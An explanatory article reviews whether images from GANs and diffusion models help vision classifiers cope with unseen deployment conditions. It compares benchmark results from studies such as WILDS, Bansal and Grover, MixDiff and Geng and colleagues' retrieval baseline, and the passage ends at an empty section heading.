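# Training on generated images to prepare vision systems for unseen deployment conditions

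## Unseen conditions and how image generators make training data

Training on generated images is a computer vision technique in which a recognition system learns from images made partly or entirely by a generator, a model that produces new pictures or video. Developers use it to reduce costs, protect privacy, make up for a lack of data, and cover conditions missing from the data they have. For example, a car maker may own millions of photographs of dry roads by day but hardly any of a sandstorm. With a generator that can draw sandstorms, the company might not have to wait for a real one. Researchers disagree about whether such images can replace real data from the missing conditions.

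Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect tumour in small patches of lymph-node tissue, using one of the ten benchmark datasets in *WILDS*. The networks averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, but only 70.3% on patches from a hospital outside the training set. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and earlier work points to staining as the main source of variation.

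This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The source conditions are those the training data came from (the first group of hospitals), and the target conditions are those the model will have to work in (the new hospital).

The 23-point gap is only a rough measurement, because accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of five to six points and the two figures come from different slides. The new hospital's patches may simply have been harder. Another experiment by Koh and colleagues controls for the difficulty of the test images by keeping them fixed. Networks that learned to find heads of wheat in photographs from one group of countries scored 49.6% in other countries. The score rose by 13.7 points, to 63.3%, when the training data also included images from those other countries. Generated images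 would have to produce a similar gain to substitute for this real target data.

The same team tried three existing training algorithms meant to cope with differences between domains. On the tumour task, all three did worse on average than ordinary training, with accuracies between 59.5% and 68.4%. These results date from 2020 and come from networks that are now old. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images to match pictures with text, has since shown much smaller drops under many shifts, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). However, *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods built on CLIP, still lists realistic deployment among the open challenges.

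Some failures in bad conditions have causes other than training data. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas in March 2026 after nine incidents, one of them fatal. The regulator is concerned that glare and dust impaired the cameras and that the software warned drivers too late or not at all. Training on more images of dusty roads may do little to help when dust obscures the camera's view.

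### What "unseen" means

Authors often call their target conditions "unseen", but they use the word for very different levels of target access. Target access is what the developer has from the target conditions: nothing, a description in words, unlabelled images, or a few labelled images.

A developer with no data from the deployment conditions faces the problem of domain generalisation, where a "domain" is a body of data from one set of conditions. Li and colleagues define the problem as training a model on one or more labelled source domains so that it performs on target domains from which it has received no samples. The differences between source domains are the only evidence of how the target might differ, so it helps to have many of them.

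When the developer has unlabelled images from the target conditions, the problem becomes domain adaptation. For example, the developer may have footage from driving through fog in which nobody has marked the cars and pedestrians. The model learns the task from labelled source images and uses the fog footage to adjust. Methods that work with a full set of target images tend to fail when only one image is available.

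Some conditions are hard to film but easy to describe. *PØDA* (Fahes, Vu and colleagues, 2022) gives driving through fire or a sandstorm as examples, and adapts a model to such conditions from a phrase alone. The method starts with a network that assigns every pixel of a clear-weather street scene to a category such as road or car. In the network's early layers, the average and spread of each feature channel carry much of a picture's style and little of its content. The method adjusts these two values until CLIP places the altered features close to a phrase such as "driving at night". It then retrains the network's final classifier on the altered features, with the original labels. It needs no image of the target condition, and it generates none because it alters only features inside the network. In 2022 it outperformed the best methods that used one real target image.

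At the most generous level, the developer has a few labelled target images. The developer can use them to tune a generator or to train the recognition system directly, so a fair test of generated data has to include direct training, which is simpler.

Researchers do not always follow these distinctions when naming their methods. The method in *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) has "generalization" in its name, but it adjusts itself on an unlabelled test image, which most people would call adaptation.

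Large pre-trained models also complicate what counts as an unseen condition. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open text-to-image generators, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. These upstream data very likely include photographs of fires and sandstorms. A developer may have no images of the target condition even though the generator was trained on thousands, in which case the condition is unseen only by the recognition system.

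### How a GAN and a diffusion model make an image

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator gets better at telling real images from generated ones, and the generator then adjusts its weights to raise the discriminator's estimates for its images. After training, the developer discards the discriminator, and the generator turns each new list of random numbers into a new image in a single pass.

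GANs, introduced in 2014, dominated early work on generated training data. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the main weaknesses of GANs as unstable training, poor control over content, and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of outputs. Mode collapse is especially a problem when the generator is meant to add variety.

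A diffusion model learns to undo damage. During training, a program takes a real image x_0 and mixes it with random noise e:

x_t = √(a_t) · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

The number a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t rises. At a_t = 0.81, the mixture is 0.9 times the image plus about 0.44 times the noise, and the picture is still easy to recognize. At the last step, the mixture is almost entirely noise. A neural network predicts e from x_t and t, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Predicting the noise is as good as predicting the image, since we can solve the formula for x_0 given x_t and e.

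To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image, and the program removes a small part of it and usually adds back a little new noise. The steps must be small because the early predictions are poor. The original procedure needed hundreds or thousands of steps, but later samplers need far fewer.

Text conditioning lets the user control what the model generates. In training, the network receives each image's caption along with the noisy image, so its predictions come to depend on the words. In Stable Diffusion, CLIP's text encoder first converts the caption into numbers. During generation, the prompt influences every denoising step. Raising the guidance strength makes the images match the prompt more closely but usually makes them less varied.

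Noising and denoising full-size images takes a lot of computation, so latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion add an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. Noising and denoising take place on the latent, and the decoder runs once at the end.

Much of the published evidence on generated training data concerns generators that are several years old. In a 2026 paper, Li, Shi and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, because most recent studies had used it.

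### Four ways of making training data

The most direct method is to generate images from text. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, inserted the names of 1,000 object classes into 80 caption templates, some of which ask for sketches or other renditions, and used Stable Diffusion to produce 1.3 million images. The class name in the prompt serves as the label, so nobody has to annotate the images. The weak point is label fidelity, the degree to which a generated image shows the class it is labelled with. Stable Diffusion draws cats and aeroplanes well, but Li, Shi and colleagues report that it often fails on a particular bird species such as the sage thrasher, or on a lymphocyte, a type of white blood cell. To improve fidelity, developers can fine-tune the generator on real examples of the class. If those examples come from the target conditions, the developer has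 moved up a level in target access, and any comparison should account for that.

The developer can instead edit a real image. The most common technique, SDEdit, adds noise to a photograph with the noising formula but stops partway, and the model denoises from there. A strength setting s between 0 and 1 sets the stopping point. With 1,000 steps and s = 0.3, the program adds noise up to step 300. Low values keep the image close to the original, while high values allow larger changes and make the label more likely to be wrong. Other editors follow written instructions, or convert the photograph into a noise pattern that the model can turn back into it, and then alter that pattern. An edit that changes one factor, such as the background, and keeps the labelled object produces a counterfactual image.

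Image translation converts pictures from one condition to another, such as day to night, while keeping their content. In the classic version, a network learns from two unlabelled collections, one per condition, which need not show the same places. This requires images of the target condition, as well as specially designed losses to stop the network from moving or deleting objects. If the objects stay in place, the original labels can be reused, so an outline drawn around a car in a daytime photograph still fits the night-time version. Translation overlaps with editing, and a text-guided editor can do the same job without a target collection, but translation has the narrower aim of converting a whole dataset to one named condition.

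Video generators produce a sequence of frames that must be consistent with each other. The input may be a prompt, a starting image or a sketch of how the scene should unfold. Video suits systems that act over time, such as cars and robots, but it is harder to label than still images because training a robot requires labels for the movements that produced the scene as well as the objects in it.

### Test sets and effective robustness

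Most classification studies start from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, and then test on images that differ from it in some way. The following test sets recur in the literature:

- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh reproduction of the original ImageNet test set.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of objects from the ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and cartoons, of 200 of the classes.
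- ImageNet-A contains real photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, had misclassified.
- DomainNet covers 345 classes in six styles, from photographs to clip art and quick drawings.
- iWildCam holds wildlife photographs of 182 species, with different cameras for training and testing.
- Waterbirds shows birds on artificially swapped land and water backgrounds.

The drops can be severe. Bansal and Grover cite a ResNet-101, a standard network of the 2010s, that performs half as well on ImageNet-Sketch as on ImageNet. Waterbirds tests whether a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, since water behind a bird predicts "waterbird" in the training data but not in general. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. All these measures evaluate a trained classifier, while scores such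 as FID, density and coverage compare the generated images with real ones.

Raw accuracy on a shifted test set can mislead, because a model that is better at everything will usually be better there too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a correction. They plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models on the standard test set against their accuracy on a shifted one, and found that the first predicted the second very closely. The fitted curve, β, gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model f achieves beyond that:

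ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

Suppose, as a made-up example, that ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically reach 60% on the shifted set, and those with 86% reach 67%. Model A, trained on real and generated images, scores 80% and 66%, so its effective robustness is 66 − 60 = 6 points. Model B, a larger network trained only on real images, scores 86% and 67%. It beats model A on the shifted set, but its effective robustness is 67 − 67 = 0 points.

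A model can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. Suppose model C trains only on generated images and scores 40% on the standard test set and 35% on the shifted set, where the curve predicts 20%. Its effective robustness is 15 points, the highest of the three, but it is wrong most of the time. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model before the intervention. If model C's network would have scored 60% on the shifted set after training on real images, its relative robustness is −25 points. A useful method should have positive effective and relative robustness.

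By that standard, little worked in 2020. Across 204 models, robustness to artificial changes such as added noise or simulated fog seldom carried over to natural shifts. Only training on larger and more diverse data helped against several natural shifts, and even that was unreliable. One network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the curve, though CLIP later scored well above it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* shows that changing the size of a training set without changing its composition affects accuracy but not effective robustness. On this evidence, a generator has to add something the source data lack, and merely producing more of the same should not be expected to help.

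### Three views

Some researchers argue that training on images from modern generators prepares a classifier for conditions missing from its real data. Others argue that any useful variety in a generator's images comes from the data it was trained on, so developers do better to pick relevant real images from that data. A third group would keep the developer's existing real images and use the generator only to edit them.

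## The case that generated images can supply missing conditions

The optimistic view is that an image generator can supply conditions missing from a developer's own photographs because its training data are more varied. A developer may have a few thousand photographs, nearly all taken in good weather, while Stable Diffusion's training data very likely include snow, night scenes, sketches and paintings. The captions in those data link each condition to words, so a developer who has never photographed a snowy road can ask for an image of one. The generator can also combine a class and a condition that rarely appear together in its training data.

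He, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?*, add that generated images might help a model overcome a shift better than real images borrowed from another domain. A developer can choose the classes and conditions of generated images when writing a prompt, but those of borrowed images are already fixed.

If this view is right, generated images should help most when the target condition is common in the generator's training data but rare in the developer's own. They should help little when the developer's data already cover the condition or when the generator cannot depict it.

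### Early tests with CLIP

He and colleagues used GLIDE, an early text-to-image diffusion model and the only good one with open code when they began. *Explore the Power of Synthetic Data on Few-shot Object Detection* (2023) later rated Stable Diffusion's images as better training data than GLIDE's, so the 2022 results may understate what models released soon after could do.

Their zero-shot test assumes that the developer has the names of the target classes but no real images of them. A language model turned each name into 200 sentences, such as "a white airplane hovering over a beach and a city", and GLIDE generated 2,000 images per class. The team used CLIP to remove images that it could not confidently match to their class, then trained a classifier on CLIP's image features, leaving CLIP unchanged.

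Across 17 datasets, average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 59.5% with a small version of CLIP and from 65.4% to 68.3% with a larger one. With the small version, the gain was only 0.5 points on ImageNet but 3.3 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.2 on ImageNet-R. The largest gain was on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.4%. He et al. attribute the uneven gains mainly to the contents of GLIDE's training data.

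On EuroSAT, a classifier trained on 16 real satellite images per class reached 85.6% accuracy, about 30 points more than one trained on the generated images. Using the real images as starting points for generation and training on both kinds raised accuracy to 88.5%. In general, the benefit of generated images shrank as the number of real images per class increased from one to 16.

CLIP learned its features from real images, so these tests do not show how well a network can learn from generated images alone. To test this, the team trained a network from scratch on 50,000 generated images of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs. It scored 28.7% on real test images, about as well as a network trained on 9,500 real ones.

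Generated images did better in pre-training, where a network learns general visual features before it sees the real training data. Networks pre-trained on 1.2 million generated images reached 83.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 84.5% for pre-training on the real ImageNet and 78.8% without pre-training. With 3.6 million generated images, accuracy was 85.2%. However, each network then trained on real CIFAR-100 images, and a developer preparing for unseen conditions has no real images of those conditions to train on.

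### Adding generated images to ImageNet

Bansal and Grover tested the optimistic view more directly in 2023. They trained ordinary classifiers from scratch, without CLIP's features, on the real photographs in ImageNet, on their equally large set of Stable Diffusion images, and on both together. Their shifted test sets included ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds.

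The accuracies below are for one network, ResNeXt-50. The effective robustness figures are averages over five networks.

| Measure | Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | Real | 78.4 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 68.5 | 40.6 |
| Accuracy (%) | Generated | 32.4 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 19.4 |
| Accuracy (%) | Real and generated | 78.4 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 39.4 |
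| Effective robustness (points) | Generated | – | 37.8 | 45.3 | 9.1 | 49.9 |
| Effective robustness (points) | Real and generated | – | 14.9 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Training on generated images alone raised effective robustness but greatly reduced accuracy. The resulting network did worse than the real-data network on every test set, including the sketches. The network trained on the mixture matched the real-data network on ImageNet and beat it by 15 points on sketches and 14 on other renditions, but it was slightly less accurate on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

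The effective robustness figures for generated images alone are hard to trust. Bansal and Grover estimated expected accuracy by fitting a straight line to ordinary classifiers. A network with about 19% accuracy on ObjectNet can have an effective robustness of 49.9 points only if its expected accuracy is about −30%, which is impossible. The line was fitted to classifiers that do far better on ImageNet, so it fails when extended to a network that scores 32%. The figures for the mixture don't have this problem, because its ImageNet accuracy is in the normal range.

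The pattern of gains fits the view that generated images can supply missing conditions. The prompts for sketches and other renditions produced images in styles that are scarce in ImageNet. Measured by FID, the generated images were closer to ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than the real photographs were, but further from ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

Further experiments on 100 ImageNet classes help explain the gains. A classifier trained only on real photographs scored 28.6% on sketches. Adding images made with the single prompt "a photo of a [class]" raised this to 35.7%, and "a rendition of a [class]" raised it to 46.3%. Using all 80 templates raised it to 48.4%. Naming the missing style therefore accounts for much of the gain, though plain photo prompts also helped.

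The generator's training data also seem to matter. When Bansal and Grover added the same number of images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet alone, accuracy on sketches did not improve. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on all of ImageNet, which made its output more like the source data. Classifiers trained on real photographs and these images scored 28.2% on sketches, compared with 40.1% for the original mixture.

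One result counts against the need for a text-to-image model. DeepAugment, an older technique, distorts real photographs by passing them through an image-to-image network with deliberately perturbed weights. On the 100 classes, it reached 45.2% on sketches and 67.2% on renditions, compared with 48.4% and 71.2% for Stable Diffusion. A developer could have achieved about four-fifths of Stable Diffusion's gain without requesting any sketches. These experiments also lack a retrieval baseline, which would train the classifier on real sketches from the upstream data.

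### Pairing each photograph with a generated variation

Bansal and Grover named some of the missing styles in their prompts, whereas Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues (2024) used no prompts in *MixDiff*. They worked with SimCLR, which learns visual features from unlabelled images. SimCLR normally makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains a network to give the two copies similar features that differ from those of other photographs.

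MixDiff replaces one of the copies with a variation of the photograph, generated by a version of Stable Diffusion that takes an image as input instead of a caption. The variation usually shows the same kind of object but differs more from the original than a crop does, which makes the network's task harder. After this training, the team froze the features and fitted a simple classifier to labelled real photographs.

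Accuracy on ImageNet was 63.3% with real images, 57.6% with generated images and 67.9% with MixDiff's pairs. The averages over six shifted test sets were 21.5%, 20.6% and 27.3%, in the same order. Generated images alone gave higher accuracy than real ones on sketches and renditions, but lower accuracy on ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and a set of photographs taken by blind people.

Part of MixDiff's advantage under shift comes from producing a better network overall. It gained 4.6 points on ImageNet and between 4.4 and 5.0 points on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and the photographs taken by blind people. Its gains were clearly larger than on ordinary photographs only for sketches (8.5 points) and renditions (11.3 points). The network still recognized only 2.2% of the images in ImageNet-A.

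The pairing appears to matter. In smaller experiments on 100 classes, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues also tried pooling the real and generated images without pairing them, and training on one kind after the other. With total training held constant, both alternatives did worse than SimCLR on real images alone. With pairing, the network needed only about half to two-thirds of the real photographs to match ordinary SimCLR under shift. This reduces the source data needed, and no version of the experiment trained on real images from the target conditions.

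### Weaknesses of models trained only on generated images

Accuracy on sketches and paintings is weak evidence of how well a model will handle camera images taken in bad weather. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, ran a wider set of tests on models that other researchers had trained on generated images. The table compares three of these models with models of the same design trained on real images. Figures are percentages, except the background drop, which is in percentage points.

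| Model and training images | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy with snow | Accuracy with fog | Accuracy kept under corruptions | Accuracy kept under attack | Accuracy kept in unusual contexts | Background drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1.2M real | 80.1 | 44.3 | 58.8 | 66.1 | 33.6 | 38.7 | 5.7 |
| ResNet-50, 1.2M generated | 42.9 | 7.1 | 23.2 | 33.5 | 5.0 | 44.5 | 8.5 |
| ViT-B, 1.2M real | 76.8 | 45.7 | 58.1 | 69.7 | 35.7 | 49.7 | 7.9 |
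| ViT-B, 16M generated | 51.0 | 18.3 | 30.6 | 49.8 | 17.4 | 50.3 | 5.4 |
| CLIP, 400M real | 68.3 | 38.2 | 51.2 | 66.8 | 12.8 | 63.1 | 5.9 |
| CLIP, 371M generated | 55.1 | 16.6 | 30.9 | 42.6 | 4.4 | 54.4 | 5.3 |

The "kept" columns give each model's accuracy under the harder condition as a share of its accuracy under the easier one. The corruptions are ten artificial effects, including snow, fog, blur and pixelation. The attack changes each pixel very slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The unusual contexts are real photographs with two uncommon features, which may be the place, the weather or the time of day. The background drop is how much accuracy fell when the testers pasted each object onto a background from another class instead of one from its own class.

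Models trained on generated images come closest to those trained on real images in tests of background and context. Two of the three generated-data models lost less accuracy than their real-data counterparts when backgrounds changed, and two kept a larger share of their accuracy in unusual contexts. These results are relative to each model's own accuracy, though. With backgrounds from the wrong class, the ViT-B trained on generated images was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the one trained on real images.

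Singh and colleagues also tested shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its outline when its texture suggests something else. Models trained on generated images tended to rely more on shape, which many researchers consider a sign of robustness. However, Singh and colleagues point out that it could also mean the generated images vary too little in texture.

The weaknesses are most serious on corrupted images. With simulated snow, accuracy fell to 7% for the ResNet-50 trained on generated images, against 44% for the one trained on real images. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the blur, noise and other flaws that occur naturally in real photographs but not in generated ones. The result is awkward for optimists, who hope to use generated images to supply conditions such as snow and fog.

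Supporters of generated training data could reply that nobody had asked the generator for degraded images. The prompts for the ViT-B's training set contained only class names. When the prompts used CLIP's 80 templates instead, which include requests for dark, pixelated and low-resolution photos, the share of accuracy kept under five of the corruptions rose from 42% to 54%. That is still below the share for the ViT-B trained on real images, which works out at 65%.

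Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, varied by test set. Models trained on generated images were mostly well calibrated on ImageNet, and to some extent on ImageNet-R, but poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because web images resemble those in the first two sets, while the odd cases in ImageNet-A are rare online. The supervised models trained on generated images were also worse at detecting when an image belonged to none of their classes.

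The best generated-data model in the study was SynCLR, which learned its features from 600 million generated images without class labels and reached 80.5% on ImageNet. In unusual contexts it kept 58% of its accuracy, compared with 54% for DINOv2, a leading model trained on 142 million real images. Under corruptions, however, SynCLR kept 62% and DINOv2 kept 84%. SynCLR's final classifier also learned from real ImageNet photographs, so the full system still used real data.

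Mixing real and generated images also helped CLIP models. With the total fixed at 371 million images, a model trained on a mixture and one trained only on real images both reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet and kept 52% of that accuracy on corrupted images. The model trained only on generated images reached 55% and kept 31%. The model trained on the mixture had the lowest calibration error of the three.

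Generated images can also improve adversarial training, in which a network trains on images with tiny changes chosen to mislead it. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, found that even crude random samples could make such training more effective on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model and no outside data to reach 70.7% accuracy under attack on the same dataset, 4.6 points above the previous best. According to *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the extra images cover the range of ordinary pictures more densely. These studies address small worst-case changes to familiar images and offer no evidence about unfamiliar weather or styles.

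### Naming the target domain in the prompt

The tests up to 2024 do not show what happens when a developer has very few photographs and knows only the name of the target condition. Li and colleagues tested this case on DomainNet in their 2026 evaluation of diffusion-based augmentation. They took 20 real photographs per class and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make five new images from each. The prompts had the form "a [domain] image of a [class]", with a domain such as "sketch" or "painting". They used real images from the five other domains only to test the classifier.

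The team compared five methods, all of which start from a real photograph:

- Real Guidance, the method of He and colleagues, applies SDEdit with a short prompt.
- GIF does the same but searches for starting noise that gives more varied images.
- DiffuseMix follows a written style instruction and joins part of the result to part of the original.
- Diff-Aug fine-tunes the generator on the photographs before altering them.
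- Diff-Mix also fine-tunes, and then redraws an object as a member of another class while keeping the background.

The accuracies were as follows, in per cent:

| Training images | Photographs | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quick drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 24.5 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| With DiffuseMix | 32.4 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
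| With Real Guidance | 42.1 | 22.4 | 5.9 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 11.4 |
| With GIF | 46.8 | 26.8 | 7.3 | 22.3 | 5.1 | 18.5 |
| With Diff-Aug | 48.9 | 26.9 | 8.1 | 20.7 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| With Diff-Mix | 49.7 | 31.6 | 11.0 | 24.7 | 5.0 | 24.9 |

Every method improved accuracy in every domain. Diff-Mix raised it by 25 points on clip art, 23 on sketches and 19 on paintings. This is good evidence that a developer can prepare a classifier for a new style without collecting any examples of it.

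But accuracy on ordinary photographs also doubled, so much of the benefit came from having more training images of any kind. Accuracy rose proportionally more on sketches and clip art, including elevenfold on sketches, but the classifier could hardly recognize a sketch to begin with, and with Diff-Mix it still got three out of four wrong. The comparison has no run with the domain name left out of the prompt, so the name's contribution can't be measured. It also has no classifier trained on a few real sketches.

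Quick drawings, which people make in a few seconds with a few lines, gained the least, and the best method reached only 5.1%. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the drawings are so different from anything Stable Diffusion can produce, which would limit the benefit of naming the style in the prompt.

The same limit applies to classes. Li and colleagues also tested four of the methods on photographs of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, with no change of domain. All four lowered the classifier's accuracy, from 41.9% to between 32.9% and 39.0%. When the team grouped the species into 123 broader orders, Diff-Mix helped slightly. Generated images of a rare species in snow would have to depict both the species and the snow accurately.

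Li and colleagues found little sign that newer generators remove these limits. They replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with version 3.5 and repeated some of their tests on ordinary, unshifted data. The new images looked better, but accuracy on common objects hardly changed. On bird species, with ten real photographs per class, accuracy with Diff-Mix fell from 73% to 60% because the newer model more often lost details such as head colour or beak shape.

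## The case that real images already collected serve better

Stable Diffusion can draw a violin in pencil because its training data contain violins and pencil sketches. A developer who needs sketches could therefore search the same data for real ones instead of generating them. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should compare the two approaches before they credit a generator with adding anything.

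Geng and colleagues started from a puzzling result. SynCLR, a model that learned its features from images generated by Stable Diffusion, outperformed a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. This was puzzling because Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B too. They suspected that SynCLR had the advantage because its developers had prompted for images suited to particular recognition tasks, while CLIP's images had not been chosen this way. A retrieval baseline removes this difference by training the classifier on relevant real images selected from the generator's own training data.

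### The data processing argument

The theoretical part of the case rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let T be the task (the true relation between images and labels), U the upstream data, G the trained generator and S the images it produces. If the generator learns about the task only from the upstream data, these form a chain:

T → U → G → S

The mutual information I(T; U) measures how much knowing U reduces uncertainty about T. According to the inequality, this quantity cannot grow along the chain:

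I(T; S) ≤ I(T; G) ≤ I(T; U)

The proof is short. We can split the information that U and S jointly carry about T in two ways:

I(T; U, S) = I(T; U) + I(T; S | U) = I(T; S) + I(T; U | S)

I(T; S | U) is the information about the task T that the generated images S add for someone who already has the upstream data U. It is zero because the images come from the upstream data and random noise unrelated to the task. So I(T; S) equals I(T; U) − I(T; U | S), and since mutual information is never negative, I(T; S) is at most I(T; U). Someone with all of LAION-2B and unlimited computing power would learn nothing more about the task from Stable Diffusion's images.

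Most developers are in a very different position. The inequality does not rule out a gain for a developer who has only a few thousand photographs, and the improvements on sketches that Bansal and Grover measured are useful whatever their source.

Prompts and filters can also bring in information from outside the upstream data. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, work out this case for language models, and the same algebra applies to images. If P stands for the prompts and filters, the limit becomes

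I(T; S) ≤ I(T; U) + I(T; P | U)

where the last term is whatever P reveals about the task that the upstream data do not. A developer who knows that the camera will sit at bumper height, for example, can write that in the prompt. However, the same words would also work as a search query, so this knowledge often helps retrieval as well.

A further limitation is that the inequality says nothing about how easy the information is to learn. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates this with encryption. Decrypting a text adds no information in the classical sense, but it makes the text far more useful to a reader who cannot break the code. Usable information is a measure that takes the reader's abilities into account. For a family V of models that predict a label Y from an image X, it is

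I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest uncertainty about the label that any model in the family can reach without the image, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with the image. Processing the data can increase the difference between the two. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that computation can create information for a learner with limited computing power. A generator might do this by producing many clear examples of something rare in its training data.

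The inequality doesn't show that retrieval is better than generation, because retrieved images also come from the upstream data and are subject to the same limit. A retrieved set leaves out nearly all of LAION-2B, whereas the generator may have learned a little from every image. Only experiments can show which makes better training data.

### Retrieval and generation on five tasks

Geng and colleagues compared training on generated images with training on real images already collected, using five classification tasks for which generated images had looked promising: ImageNet, textures, aircraft models, car models and flower species.

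A language model wrote captions for each class, sometimes adding a background or a neighbouring object. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated images from the captions.

To find real images, the team searched LAION-2B in two ways. Caption matching collected every image whose caption contained the name of a class. This works well for a name like "fire lily" but less well for "lined texture", which few people would write in a caption. Nearest-neighbour retrieval used CLIP to convert each class name into a set of search queries, then collected the images whose content or caption was closest to a query in CLIP's feature space. For each task, the team kept the method that gave higher accuracy on validation images, which was caption matching for aircraft and flowers and nearest-neighbour retrieval for the other three. They also removed retrieved images that duplicated test images.

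The team then applied the same kind of filter to both collections, using CLIP to score how well each image matched its label and keeping the top 30% in each class. They fine-tuned a CLIP model, ViT-B/16, on each collection separately and measured its accuracy in two ways. Zero-shot accuracy is the fine-tuned model's accuracy without further training. Linear probing measures how good the model's features are by freezing them and training a simple classifier on them with the benchmark's own real training images.

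The linear probing results for FGVC-Aircraft, the aircraft benchmark, were as follows:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9 |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7 |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7 |
| 500,000 generated | about 72 |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72 |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7 |

In Geng and colleagues' aircraft tests, training on 139,000 generated images raised accuracy by 3.8 points, while training on the same number of retrieved images raised it by 17.8. It took 500,000 generated images to match the gain from 15,000 retrieved ones, and even then the model trained on generated images had lower zero-shot accuracy (28.9% against 39.5%). They note that the generated aircraft look broadly right but often have the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels. Such images may improve a model's features for aircraft in general without teaching it to tell an Airbus A320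 from similar planes. Visual flaws left by the generator also explain part of the gap.

Training on 110,000 generated images raised zero-shot accuracy on textures from 56.3% to 59.6%, but training on generated images sometimes lowered it on ImageNet, cars and flowers. Retrieved real images never reduced accuracy, and they matched or beat an equal number of generated images on every task.

The CLIP model in these experiments was trained on LAION-2B, which probably included many of the retrieved aircraft images. If so, much of the 17.8-point gain came from training the model on relevant images again, this time with class labels. This fits the suspicion that choosing suitable images explains much of SynCLR's success. It also shows that a network can fail to learn much of what its training data contains the first time, so a limit on information is a poor guide to accuracy.

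The team varied the experiment in several ways:

- Images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.3 also fell short of retrieved images on ImageNet and aircraft. Version 1.1 learned from the whole of LAION-2B, and the later versions received extra training on selected parts of it.
- Prompts based on captions of the retrieved images did not close the gap.
- Some retrieved images resembled the benchmarks' own training images (5.6% for ImageNet and at most 3.5% for the other tasks). Removing them made little difference.
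- Adding generated aircraft to the full set of retrieved ones gave a model that was better than one trained on generated images alone, but clearly worse than one trained on retrieved images alone.

The last result is especially damaging for generated images, because it suggests that they offered nothing on this task to complement the retrieved ones.

Geng and colleagues could test only early versions of Stable Diffusion in this way, because at the time no other modern text-to-image models had training data the public could search. Newer generators would not necessarily have done better. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 classified 45.5% of real test images correctly when trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 19.3% when trained on images from the newer Flux-dev, and 73.0% when trained on real ImageNet photographs.

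### Adding retrieved images to ImageNet

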